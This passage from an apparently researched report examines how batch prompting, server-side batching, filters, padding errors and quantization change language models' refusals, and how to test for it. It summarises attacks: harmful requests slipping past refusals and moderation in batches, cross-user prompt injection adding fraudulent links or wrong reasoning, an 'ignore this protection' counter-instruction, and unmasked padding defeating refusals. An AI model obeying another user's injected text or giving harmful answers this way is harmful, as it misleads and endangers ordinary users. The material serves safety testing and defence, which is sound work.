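Their results are consistent with both accounts. Supervised training removed 42 per cent of Llama's harmful answers on JailbreakBench and 65 per cent of Phi's, so unfamiliarity may well have been part of the problem. But DPO also gave the models examples of the response to avoid, which supervised training did not, so it may be more effective for teaching almost any refusal, whatever caused the failure.

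DPO changed the hidden states less than it changed behaviour. On a scale where 0 is the refusal signal for a harmless single prompt and 1 is the signal for a harmful one, batch prompts rose from 0.147 before DPO to 0.404 afterwards. A model can therefore refuse almost every harmful question in these batches with less than half the signal that a single harmful prompt produces. Either a moderate signal is enough, or the training also changed something this measurement does not capture.

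For a developer, the exact cause matters less than the fact that five hundred examples and a small adjustment to the weights nearly closed the gap in two models. Kim and colleagues didn't train a commercial model, and they leave open whether a more elaborate batch prompt could defeat the repair. They also found that moderation filters flagged harmful questions less often in batches, which makes a repair inside the model more valuable.

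### When one user's text changes another user's answer

The museum's combined prompts would also carry a risk that doesn't involve refusal. A visitor could include an instruction for the other visitors' answers in a question, and the model might follow it. Yue and Yao tested this with 150 such instructions. Some added unwanted content, such as a link to a fraudulent website, and others changed the reasoning so that the answers were wrong. Jailbreak tests check whether the person who sends a harmful request gets a harmful answer, but this attack can harm someone who asked an ordinary question.

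With five questions in each prompt and greedy decoding, the instructions succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 69.8 per cent with Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 62.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B, the least affected of the seven models. Instructions aimed at the reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on maths problems from 92.0 to 24.6 per cent. More capable models were generally easier to manipulate, perhaps because they follow instructions better, although Claude-3.5-Sonnet was an exception. Using ten questions instead of five made little difference.

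Yue and Yao then added an instruction to treat each question independently. Claude-3.5-Sonnet's rate fell to 0.7 per cent, but GPT-4o's fell only to 46.2 per cent. When the attacker's text also included an instruction to ignore this protection, the rates rose to 1.7 per cent for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 80.9 per cent for GPT-4o. All the models tested are old, so the results are better evidence that this type of risk exists than of how large it is now.

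A probe on the last token of the prompt was more reliable for the two small models it was tested on. It distinguished manipulated batches from normal ones with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and on whether the probe had seen the same instructions in training. A service could use such a probe to find suspicious batches and process their questions one at a time, though it would lose the usual saving from batching those questions.

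To find out how the interference happens, Yue and Yao replaced individual internal values from one run of Llama-3.2-3B with those from a contrasting run and checked whether the output changed. They identified a few attention heads, which are components of the attention layers, that helped cause the interference and attended mostly to the attacker's instruction. The analysis used a small set of prompts, so it may not cover every form of the attack.

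None of these experiments used questions from real customers of a service that combines them in one prompt. If one customer's question changed another customer's answer, the solo-batch gap would exclude most of the resulting harm, because it counts harmful answers to harmful requests. A solo test can't detect this harm either, because its prompt contains only one user's question.

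## Do filters, batch services and serving faults add to the gap?

The model is only one part of the system people use. Filters, batch APIs and faults in the serving software can each make that system more or less safe than a single-prompt test suggests. Researchers have measured some of these effects in experiments, but there is little evidence of how large they are in live services.

### Moderation filters

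Many services run a moderation filter alongside the model. This classifier reads the user's prompt, the model's response or both, and blocks text it labels harmful. Kim and colleagues found that three such filters detected fewer harmful requests in batch prompts than when each request was sent alone.

A filter like this can make a service safer in both conditions and still make the solo test more misleading. Let *h* be the model's harmful-answer rate and *m* the share of those answers that the filter misses. The gap for the whole system is then

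*h*(batch) × *m*(batch) − *h*(solo) × *m*(solo)

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests sent alone and 5 per cent of those sent in batch prompts, and the filter misses 20 per cent of the harmful answers to solo requests and 50 per cent of those to batched requests. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.4 per cent of solo requests and 2.5 per cent of batched ones. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.1, but the rate measured in solo tests falls from 40 per cent of the batched rate to 16 per cent. If the model's own rate were 5 per cent in both conditions, the filter would create a gap of 1.5 points.

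An operator that combines its customers' questions can avoid part of this problem by filtering each question before adding it to the prompt. In the museum example, the filter would then receive the same text as in a solo test. Filtering this way does not help if one visitor writes several questions in a single message, unless the software can separate them reliably. Server-side batching keeps each prompt separate, so it should affect a filter only through rounding, as with any other model.

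Providers also build filters into their own services. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists the Claude models with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Claude-4.6-Sonnet, which Kim and colleagues tested, is not on the list, so their results do not show how well these classifiers handle batch prompts.

### Batch APIs and immediate services

A batch API keeps each request in its own prompt, so it does not cause the interference between questions that occurs in batch prompting. It could still differ from the provider's immediate service if it ran a different version of the model or applied different filters.

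According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, each request in a batch takes the same parameters as a request to the immediate service, including the model name. The *Batch API FAQ* adds that most, but not all, of OpenAI's models are available in batches. Neither page specifies whether the same name always refers to the same version in both services, or whether both apply the same filters.

Anthropic states in *Batch processing* that all its active models are available in batches and that it processes each request independently. When a request uses tools such as web search, the batch service runs the same procedure as the immediate service but can take more steps before pausing.

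A tester could easily miscount refusals in Anthropic's batches. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused request comes back marked "succeeded", with "refusal" as the reason the response stopped. A tester who counted every "succeeded" result as an answer would record a refusal rate of zero.

One documented difference could make the batch service stricter than the immediate one. In the immediate service, a customer can name up to three fallback models, and Anthropic automatically runs the next one if the first model declines a request. The batch service rejects this option. If a model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and a fallback model answers 10 of those 980, the immediate service answers 30 requests and the batch service answers 20. This affects only customers who turn the option on, and they can still resend refused batch requests themselves.

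Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service, and customers can add a filter called Guardrails. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four operations that the filter works with, all for immediate requests. Batch jobs are not on the list, although AWS does not expressly exclude them. A customer who uses Guardrails for a chatbot may therefore not have the same protection for a nightly batch.

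AWS also provides an operation that checks any text without running a model. A customer could use it on the results of a batch job before anyone reads them. *Using responsible AI principles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference* (2024), a short summary of an article on Amazon's machine-learning blog, also describes applying guardrails to the outputs as a later step.

AWS's Bedrock also does not support tool calls in batch jobs, so a model that can search or run code in the immediate service may have to answer without those tools in a batch. That could change how useful a harmful answer is, even if the model refuses equally often.

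None of these documents gives refusal rates for the two kinds of service, so we can't tell from them whether a gap exists. This uncertainty also affects safety tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend their batch APIs for running evaluations, at half the normal price. A tester who uses a batch API measures the batch service instead of the one that chatbot users reach, even if each prompt contains only one question.

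### A fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one of these faults to an operation that sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The fault affected how the software chose each token. Claude normally draws the next token at random from the most probable candidates, which together cover 99 or 99.9 per cent of the probability. The models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips and sorting them takes time. Anthropic had been using a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. But a fault in the compiler, which translates code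 into instructions for Google's TPU chips, sometimes made the method drop the most probable token.

A workaround had hidden this problem since December 2024. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August 2025 because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The company later confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected two other models.

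This kind of fault can change a response much more than rounding can, because the faulty shortcut could remove a token that was far ahead, whereas rounding normally changes the order of two tokens only if their scores are close. In an invented example, a model gives "I", which would begin "I can't help with that", a probability of 97 per cent, "Sorry" 2 per cent and "Sure" 1 per cent. If the software drops "I", the other two share all the probability, and the chance of "Sure" rises from 1 to about 33 per cent. The model might still refuse later in the response. Anthropic reported no effect on refusals, so the example shows only what such a fault could do.

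Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures, and releases them to a small group first. It acknowledged that its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The batch-dependent fault could also make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

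A fault that affects little traffic is hard to find with a short benchmark. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the batch-dependent fault affected, but a separate routing error initially sent 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, an average of two or three of StrongREJECT's 313 requests would be affected. The share later reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, or about 50 of the 313, so the result would have depended heavily on when the tester ran the benchmark.

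Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which is slightly less efficient, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. The incident is evidence that a fault in a major commercial service can depend on batch size, but it is not evidence that batching made Claude less safe.

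### Padding

Some software can process a batch only if all its prompts have the same length, so it lengthens the shorter ones with meaningless tokens called padding. If the museum's three prompts had 900, 905 and 920 tokens, the software would add 20 padding tokens to the first and 15 to the second. The amount of padding a prompt gets therefore depends on the longest prompt in its batch.

Correct masking prevents the padding from influencing the answer. In an attention layer, each earlier token receives a score *s*, and its share of the model's attention is

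e^*s* / (sum of e^*s* over all tokens that the model can attend to)

The mask sets the score of every padding token to minus infinity, which makes e^*s* zero. Without the mask, padding takes attention away from the real text. If two real tokens and three padding tokens all had a score of 0, each would receive 20 per cent of the attention, so padding would receive 60 per cent in total. With the mask, the two real tokens would receive 50 per cent each. The extra length may still change the order of some additions, but this causes only the small rounding effects of ordinary server-side batching.

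In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the mask is wrong. They added padding to prompts for ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and set the mask so that the models treated the padding as real text. They tested safety on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. It refused most of them when there was little padding, but gave harmful answers to 77.5 per cent with the largest amount.

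The danger of such an error depends partly on whether anyone notices it. Both Llama 2 models and the small Qwen-1.8B wrote much worse answers after only four padding tokens. With more padding, one Llama 2 model answered a simple question with a string of unrelated words, which an operator would probably spot quickly. Llama-3.1-8B was not among the models whose quality fell severely, so its answers to ordinary questions might look normal while its refusals failed.

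Himelstein and colleagues describe padding errors as a recurring problem in production, but the two examples they cite are forum discussions from 2022 and 2023 about Hugging Face's Transformers library. Their experiment shows how much damage a missing mask can do, but it does not estimate how often masks are missing in deployed systems. Some servers do not need this padding because they use continuous batching, which, as Hugging Face describes it, joins prompts of different lengths end to end.

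The error may be more likely in a researcher's own test script than in a commercial service. A script that calls the Transformers library directly and omits the mask could record harmful answers that the deployed model would not give, so the test would underestimate the model's safety.

### Weights stored at lower precision

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, is a useful comparison because operators often use it for the same reason as batching, to serve more requests on the same hardware. The 13-billion-weight model in the example from Kwon and colleagues takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Using 4 bits would reduce that to about 6.5 gigabytes, freeing enough memory for about 12 more requests of 2,048 tokens.

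Storing weights in fewer bits makes them less accurate. A weight stored in *b* bits can take only 2^*b* values: 256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 4 at 2 bits. If those values were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the largest rounding error would be about 0.004 at 8 bits, 0.07 at 4 bits and 0.33 at 2 bits. Real methods reduce the error by using a separate range for each small group of weights, but 2-bit storage still changes the model substantially.

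Kadadekar reports that quantization changes safety behaviour much more than server-side batching does. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) estimates that the effects of quantization are about 100 times as large, at tens of percentage points compared with tenths of a point for batching. The largest effects come from extreme compression, including a 35-point drop in safety at about 2 bits. The ratio would be much smaller at 4 bits, as the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B showed.

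This ranking also lacks independent evidence, because the comparison between quantization and batching rests on companion studies from Kadadekar's own project, all on models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Kadadekar cites other researchers who found that compression can alter safety behaviour in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss, but their work supports only the claim that quantization matters. The ranking does not extend to batch prompting, since harmful-answer rates rose by at least 40 points in Kim and colleagues' main test, which used a template that also discouraged refusal.

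Checking a compressed model's answer quality is not a reliable substitute for testing its refusals. Banterhearts Research Lab found that safety fell 13.9 times as fast as quality in Llama-3.2-1B at about 3 bits. In Llama-3.2-3B, safety scores tended to rise as quality fell, because the model refused too much. This evidence comes from only two small models.

Quantization does not by itself create a solo-batch gap, because a compressed model uses the same altered weights whether it handles one request or 32. But if evaluators test the full-precision model and the operator deploys a compressed one, the test would give an inaccurate measure of the deployed model's safety, even without either kind of batching.

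## How should a model that will be served in batches be tested?

A tester should give the model the same harmful requests one at a time, repeat that run, and then give them in batches arranged as in the product. People should read every answer whose label changes. For batch prompting, which puts several questions in one prompt, a hundred requests are enough to reveal a gap as large as the one Kim and colleagues measured. Server-side batching, which computes separate requests together, changes so few labels that most standard lists of harmful requests are too short to reveal its effect.

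### Start from the product

The kind of batching determines what the tester has to vary. For server-side batching, the tester keeps each prompt the same and changes the number of requests on the server. For batch prompting, the tester changes the text of the prompt. If the product uses a batch API, the tester sends the same requests through that API and through the immediate one. If a museum's software combines visitors' questions into one prompt and sends it to a busy server, the tester should change the prompt text and the number of requests separately.

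An operator knows whether its own software combines questions, but often can't see how many other requests share the server. A customer of a commercial service can't get the server to itself, so it can't test how the model responds when the server processes a request alone. It can repeat the test at quiet and busy hours, but any difference might also come from a software update between the two runs. Only the provider, or an operator that runs its own servers, can compare solo and batched requests while keeping the software the same.

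### Solo, solo again, batched

The second solo run shows how much the answers vary without batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call it an identity control and treat it as compulsory, because without it a tester can't attribute a difference to batching. Their control showed no changes in any valid run. If a service picks tokens at random, some answers will change between solo runs, so the tester needs to compare two rates of disagreement. If 39 labels out of 1,000 differ between the solo runs and 41 differ between a solo run and the batched run, batching has added almost no instability.

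The tester also has to confirm that the requests really shared a batch. Sending them at the same moment doesn't guarantee this, and Kadadekar could verify it for only 22.1 per cent of cases in his study of neighbouring requests. An operator can check by logging which requests the server's scheduler batched together during the test.

Testing at a typical batch size and a peak one is probably enough for rounding effects, since the size of the disturbance hardly changed between batches of 2 and 64 requests in the small model that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured. A software fault may appear only at particular batch sizes, as one did at Anthropic in 2025. A short run of ordinary questions at many batch sizes can check for such faults before the main test.

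Each run should include capability questions, such as multiple-choice questions with known answers, as a control for general instability. Good accuracy on these can't replace the refusal test, as the maths results for batch prompting showed. The run should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to check whether batching makes the model refuse too much.

### Reading the changed answers

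Automatic labels are good enough to find candidates, but people have to confirm them. Kadadekar reviewed his candidate flips alone, so he could not measure how often a second person would have disagreed. With two reviewers, a tester can report Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 17 of 63 cases (27 per cent) and agree on 57 (90 per cent). If each accepted 27 per cent of cases at random, they would agree 61 per cent of the time, so *κ* is about 0.76. A third reviewer can settle the other six cases.

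Reviewers should not know which answers came from a batch. In Kadadekar's study of neighbouring requests, the automatic judge received only the prompt and the response, so information about the other requests could not bias its judgements. Testers can easily take the same precaution with human reviewers if they remove the numbering from answers to batch prompts.

This review takes little time for server-side batching. At the rates in Kadadekar's first seven models, about 230 of 1,900 answers would change in wording and about 10 would change label. Reviewers could read all 10 and a sample of the roughly 220 whose wording changed but whose label did not. The sample matters because an automatic judge can also miss a real flip, for instance when a response opens with an apology and then gives the harmful answer.

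### What to record

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty consider a flip rate meaningless unless it is reported with the sequence length and batch size. The results also depend on the processor. Their early runs on an older Nvidia chip, the Tesla T4, found no effect from batching because its software happened to use batch-invariant code. The same operation also gave identical results in every batch on an Apple computer.

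Kadadekar's record of his kernel experiment is a good example to follow. It lists the processor (an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory), the versions of vLLM and two supporting libraries, 16-bit weights, a maximum length of 2,048 tokens and temperature 0. A tester should also record the actual batch sizes, the load on the server, the system prompt and the judge. For batch prompting, the tester should add the full template and the rule for combining questions.

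The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, recommends documenting the provider, any known serving details and whether safeguards were on. It also advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the judge's decisions. Publishing those logs is risky because they may contain usable harmful answers. Kadadekar recommends releasing summaries and descriptions of the test cases but withholding the harmful prompts and responses.

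### Testing a batch prompt

For batch prompting, the tester should use the operator's real template, the usual number of questions per prompt, and the software's own rule for choosing and ordering them. Recorded traffic is the best source of harmless requests to batch with the harmful ones, but it is an imperfect guide to future traffic because users change what they ask. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that when language models are put to open-ended use, past conversations alone cannot establish what people will type next. The test report should therefore describe the traffic the tester assumed.

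Testing the real template shows whether the product has a problem, but not what causes it. To find the cause, the tester runs two versions of the template, both with one question and with the usual number. One version contains the operator's full instructions, and the other contains only what the software needs to separate the answers. The figures below are invented.

| | One question | Six questions |
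|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 1% | 4% |
| Operator's full instructions | 1% | 12% |

With minimal instructions, adding questions raises the harmful-answer rate by 3 percentage points. With the full instructions, it raises the rate by 11. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(12 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 8 points

Here the operator could reduce the rate from 12 to 4 per cent by rewriting its instructions, without giving up batch prompting. If the minimal version had also reached 12 per cent with six questions, rewriting the instructions would not have lowered the rate. The experiment by Kim and colleagues can't distinguish between these situations because it has no figure for several questions without instructions against refusing.

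An interaction is harder to measure than a single gap between two rates because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. If the rates are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 8-point interaction is about 4.5 points with 313 harmful requests in each cell. With 100 requests in each cell, it is about 8 points, so the result would be borderline.

The judge should see each answer next to its own question. The tester should also count the harmless questions that the model declined because a harmful one was in the same prompt. A model that refuses the whole prompt gives no harmful answer, but it also leaves other users' harmless questions unanswered.

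### Comparing the paired answers

Each request has a solo answer and a batched answer, so the tester can compare them in pairs. Let *n* be the number of harmful requests, *b* the number with a harmful answer only in the batch (unsafe flips), and *c* the number with a harmful answer only when alone (safe flips). The solo-batch gap is

(*b* − *c*) / *n*

McNemar's exact test uses only the requests whose label changed. If batching had no tendency in either direction, each flip would be as likely to be unsafe as safe, like the toss of a fair coin. With *m* = *b* + *c* flips, of which the larger group contains *k*, the two-sided probability of a split at least that uneven is

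*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, *k*) + C(*m*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*m*, *m*)] / 2^*m*

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. (If *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1.)

Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 requests when each is alone and 30 in batches, with 15 unsafe flips and 5 safe ones. The gap is 1 percentage point and *p* is 0.041, so chance would produce a split this uneven about once in 24 tests. The 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

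1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

or 0.9 points, which puts the true gap between about 0.1 and 1.9 points. If the tester had ignored the pairing and compared 2 per cent with 3 per cent as if they came from different requests, the margin would have been 1.4 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

The test assumes that each request counts once, so a tester who tries five batch sizes should choose one in advance for the main result or use a method that allows for repeated measurements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has applied one such method, the generalised linear mixed model, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A mixed model can include a separate baseline difficulty for each request, so five results from one borderline request do not count as five independent results.

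Random sampling adds noise, which the tester can reduce by trying each request several times. If every request has a 2 per cent chance of a harmful answer on each try, 1,000 requests with one try per condition give a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Five tries per condition reduce it to about 0.55 points. With repeated tries, the tester compares each request's average in the two conditions instead of using McNemar's test on single answers.

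### How many requests are enough

A test needs few requests to detect a gap of 50 percentage points. If 50 of 100 requests flip to unsafe and none flip to safe, *p* is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even 20 requests would give a significant result 98 per cent of the time. An operator can therefore check its template for a problem of that size in an afternoon.

Server-side batching needs far longer lists. At a flip rate of 0.16 per cent, Kadadekar's corrected estimate for three small models, 100 requests produce an average of 0.16 flips, so most tests of that size will find none. A list of 1,000 produces 1.6, and the chance of seeing no flips at all is still

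(1 − 0.0016)^1000 ≈ 0.20

To exclude a rate of 0.16 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs enough requests without a flip to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,870

That is about 1,900 requests. At five seconds per answer, the two solo runs would take a little over five hours. The true rate may be even lower, since Kadadekar confirmed only 17 flips among 31,410 responses, or 0.05 per cent. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 5,500 requests.

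It is harder to tell which way the flips go than whether they happen. Five flips in the same direction give a *p* of 0.0625, so the tester needs at least six to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. The table applies this to three benchmarks. The last column assumes that every flip is unsafe, which is the easiest case to detect.

| Benchmark | Requests | Highest flip rate consistent with no flips (95% confidence) | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
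|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 3.0% | 8 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 2.5 points |
| AILuminate, official list | 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.07 points |

If only two-thirds of the flips were unsafe, the tester would need about 68 flips to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the imbalance. At a flip rate of 0.16 per cent, that would take more than 42,000 requests. Few operators will run that many, so for most of them it is more realistic to estimate an upper limit on the flip rate than to determine whether flips tend to be unsafe.

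An operator that can read the model's token scores can count the steps where batching might change the chosen token, without waiting for a change to occur. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how much batching shifts the logit gap, which is the difference between the scores of the top two tokens. They then counted the steps where the gap was smaller than the 99.9th percentile of those shifts. They preferred this count to the flip rate because flips were too rare to compare reliably, whereas every step contributes to the count. A tester could do the same for the opening words of refusals. However, no one appears to have checked how well the count predicts changed refusals, and some reversals in larger models happened at wide gaps, so it can supplement the paired test but shouldn't replace it.

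### What a null result can claim

A result of "no significant difference" may mean that batching has no effect or that the test was too small to find one. These cases are distinguished by the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the test had a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of detecting. Kadadekar's study of neighbouring requests found no overall effect, with a minimum detectable effect of 4.7 percentage points. On a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, an increase just under that limit would mean almost 4,700 more failures to refuse each day.

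*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends fixing the target detectable rate, the sampling method and the decision rule before deciding on deployment, and reporting the claim that the data support as well as the raw observation. After a run of StrongREJECT with no flips, a tester would report that batching changed no refusals, and that the flip rate on this kind of request, with this model and serving stack, is therefore probably below 1 per cent.

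There is no standard for how small a gap must be before an operator can ignore it. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), which compares cheaper ways of running benchmarks with a reference run at batch size 1, sets no general tolerance because the acceptable change depends on the application. It instead reports each change with its sign. Refusal tests need the sign too, because a 1-point rise in harmful answers calls for a different decision than a 1-point fall. An operator still needs to set its own limit before the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

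### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Kind of batching | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the exact serving stack | Both | Measures the gap in the product | New tests after changes; results harder to compare |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Server-side | Makes answers independent of the batch | Slower service |
| Split combined prompts | Batch prompting | Restores the solo prompt | Most of the token saving |
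| Train on batched prompts | Batch prompting | Teaches the model to refuse within a batch | Access to the weights; risk of excessive refusals |

Kadadekar mainly recommends testing the exact serving stack. He argues that if a deployment choice changes how the software runs the model, the safety test should use it too. He does not advise operators to stop batching. The practical objection is that serving stacks change constantly. A new processor, software version or prompt template can invalidate the last result, and running a full test of several thousand requests after every update would be expensive.

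Testers can use a small set of borderline requests to check between full tests whether an update has changed anything. Such a set can't show how often flips occur in service, but Kadadekar's repeat of his first study suggests that it is more likely to reveal a change than a random set of the same size.

A more fundamental objection is that results would no longer be comparable. If each company tests under its own load and template, a difference between refusal rates of 98 and 96 per cent may reflect their servers rather than their models. Companies can address this by publishing the solo and served results together. The solo results allow comparisons between models, and the difference between the solo and served results shows how serving affects the product. Both runs need the same judge and scoring rules. The Network similarly advises that scoring should always be comparable, while how strict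 the settings for generating answers should be depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

Batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, remove the need for most server-side tests. If the answers are identical in every batch, the solo result holds under any load, and the tester only has to check on a sample that the texts match. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that these kernels about double the running time, although some implementations have added less. They estimate that 32-bit precision, the other option, roughly doubles memory use and computation. Checking only the risky steps takes less computation, but it still meant recomputing 8 to 18.6 per cent of all steps for the models they looked at.

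These kernels make a model consistent, but not necessarily safer. If a borderline request gets a harmful answer under the fixed order of addition, it will get the same answer every time under greedy decoding, so a solo test can find the failure. If an operator's flip rate is already far below its solo harmful-answer rate, the extra computing might be more useful for a second safety check on the answers.

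Splitting a combined prompt into separate questions before the model sees it should remove the gap that batch prompting causes, because each question then arrives in the same form as in the solo test. No published experiment seems to have tested this. The operator would also lose most of the token savings from combining questions. With 12 worked examples in every prompt, six separate questions use more than four times as much text as six combined ones. Sending the separate prompts in parallel can recover much of the lost time, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

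The museum could save money by sending only suspicious questions separately, but its protection would then depend on the filter that picks them out. In tests by Kim and colleagues on harmful questions sent alone, Llama Guard 4 detected 92 per cent, OpenAI's moderation service 69 per cent and Microsoft's Azure service 37 per cent. At those rates, between 8 and 63 per cent of the harmful questions would stay in the combined prompts. Like filtering each question, splitting can fail if the software doesn't recognise that one visitor's message contains several questions.

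Training on batched prompts nearly eliminated harmful answers in the two open models that Kim and colleagues trained, and it keeps the savings of batch prompting. Only developers and operators who can adjust a model's weights can do this, so customers of a closed service have to rely on the provider. After the training, the tester should repeat the whole protocol, including the harmless questions that sound dangerous, with templates that the model did not see in training.

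An operator that uses batch prompting for public questions therefore has good reason to send each question separately until it has tested its own batch template. If the documents come from a trusted source and no user can add a request, the savings from batch prompting may well be worth keeping. For server-side batching, a paired test is a reasonable first step, and batch-invariant kernels make most sense where a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

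### Should quantization come first?

Kadadekar advises operators to check quantization before server-side batching, because quantization had the larger effect in his project's experiments. He would then test batching on the exact model and software in use, and test the effects of particular neighbouring requests last. Checking quantization first is sound for an operator that compresses its model heavily and sends one question per prompt, because a limited testing budget should go to the larger risk.

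An operator that combines users' questions should test that practice first, since Kadadekar's ranking does not cover batch prompting.

The tester can also measure the separate effects of compression and batching in one series of runs. The original model answers requests one at a time, then the compressed model does the same, and then the compressed model answers in batches, as it will in the product. Suppose the harmful-answer rates are 2.0, 4.0 and 4.1 per cent. Compression then accounts for 2.0 of the 2.1 percentage points between the first and last runs, and batching for 0.1. Without the middle run, the tester might attribute the whole difference to batching.

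### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and preliminary, and cover choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, lists comparability across models and "external validity tied to real-world use" among the draft's principles. External validity means that a test result also holds in practice.

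Those two principles conflict when testing for batching. A fixed single-prompt test makes models easier to compare, but a test under the operator's own load or template is closer to actual use. The draft also lists cost control as a principle, which limits how many conditions a tester can try.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or the conditions of the task environment, although these may cause random or systematic variation. Batch prompting is clearly one of these factors because it changes the format of the prompt. Server-side batching also fits the purpose of the warning, but a tester could follow its wording without thinking of batch size.

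The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and make reliability a design principle of its own. They run each task five times and vary the wording of prompts, the format of data and infrastructure conditions such as service errors and timeouts. The same procedure could easily include batch size.

The Network's July 2026 guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, warns evaluators that answers can vary even at temperature zero because of "batching effects on the provider side". It also advises them to match the conditions of use as far as is practical, and to watch for providers serving a model degraded by quantization or software faults. To detect this, evaluators should compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This check might reveal a serious fault, but it would not detect a flip rate of 0.16 per cent.

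However, the Network's guidance mainly concerns tests of what models can do, and it excludes refusal testing. Its advice on serving conditions applies just as well to refusals, but evaluators who follow the guidance aren't expected to use it that way.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for model developers. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A solo test on a documented server could satisfy the reproducibility requirement. Its external validity is harder to defend if the developer knows that customers put several users' questions into one prompt but has tested only single questions. This is an interpretation of a general requirement, which does not specifically tell developers to test models in batches.
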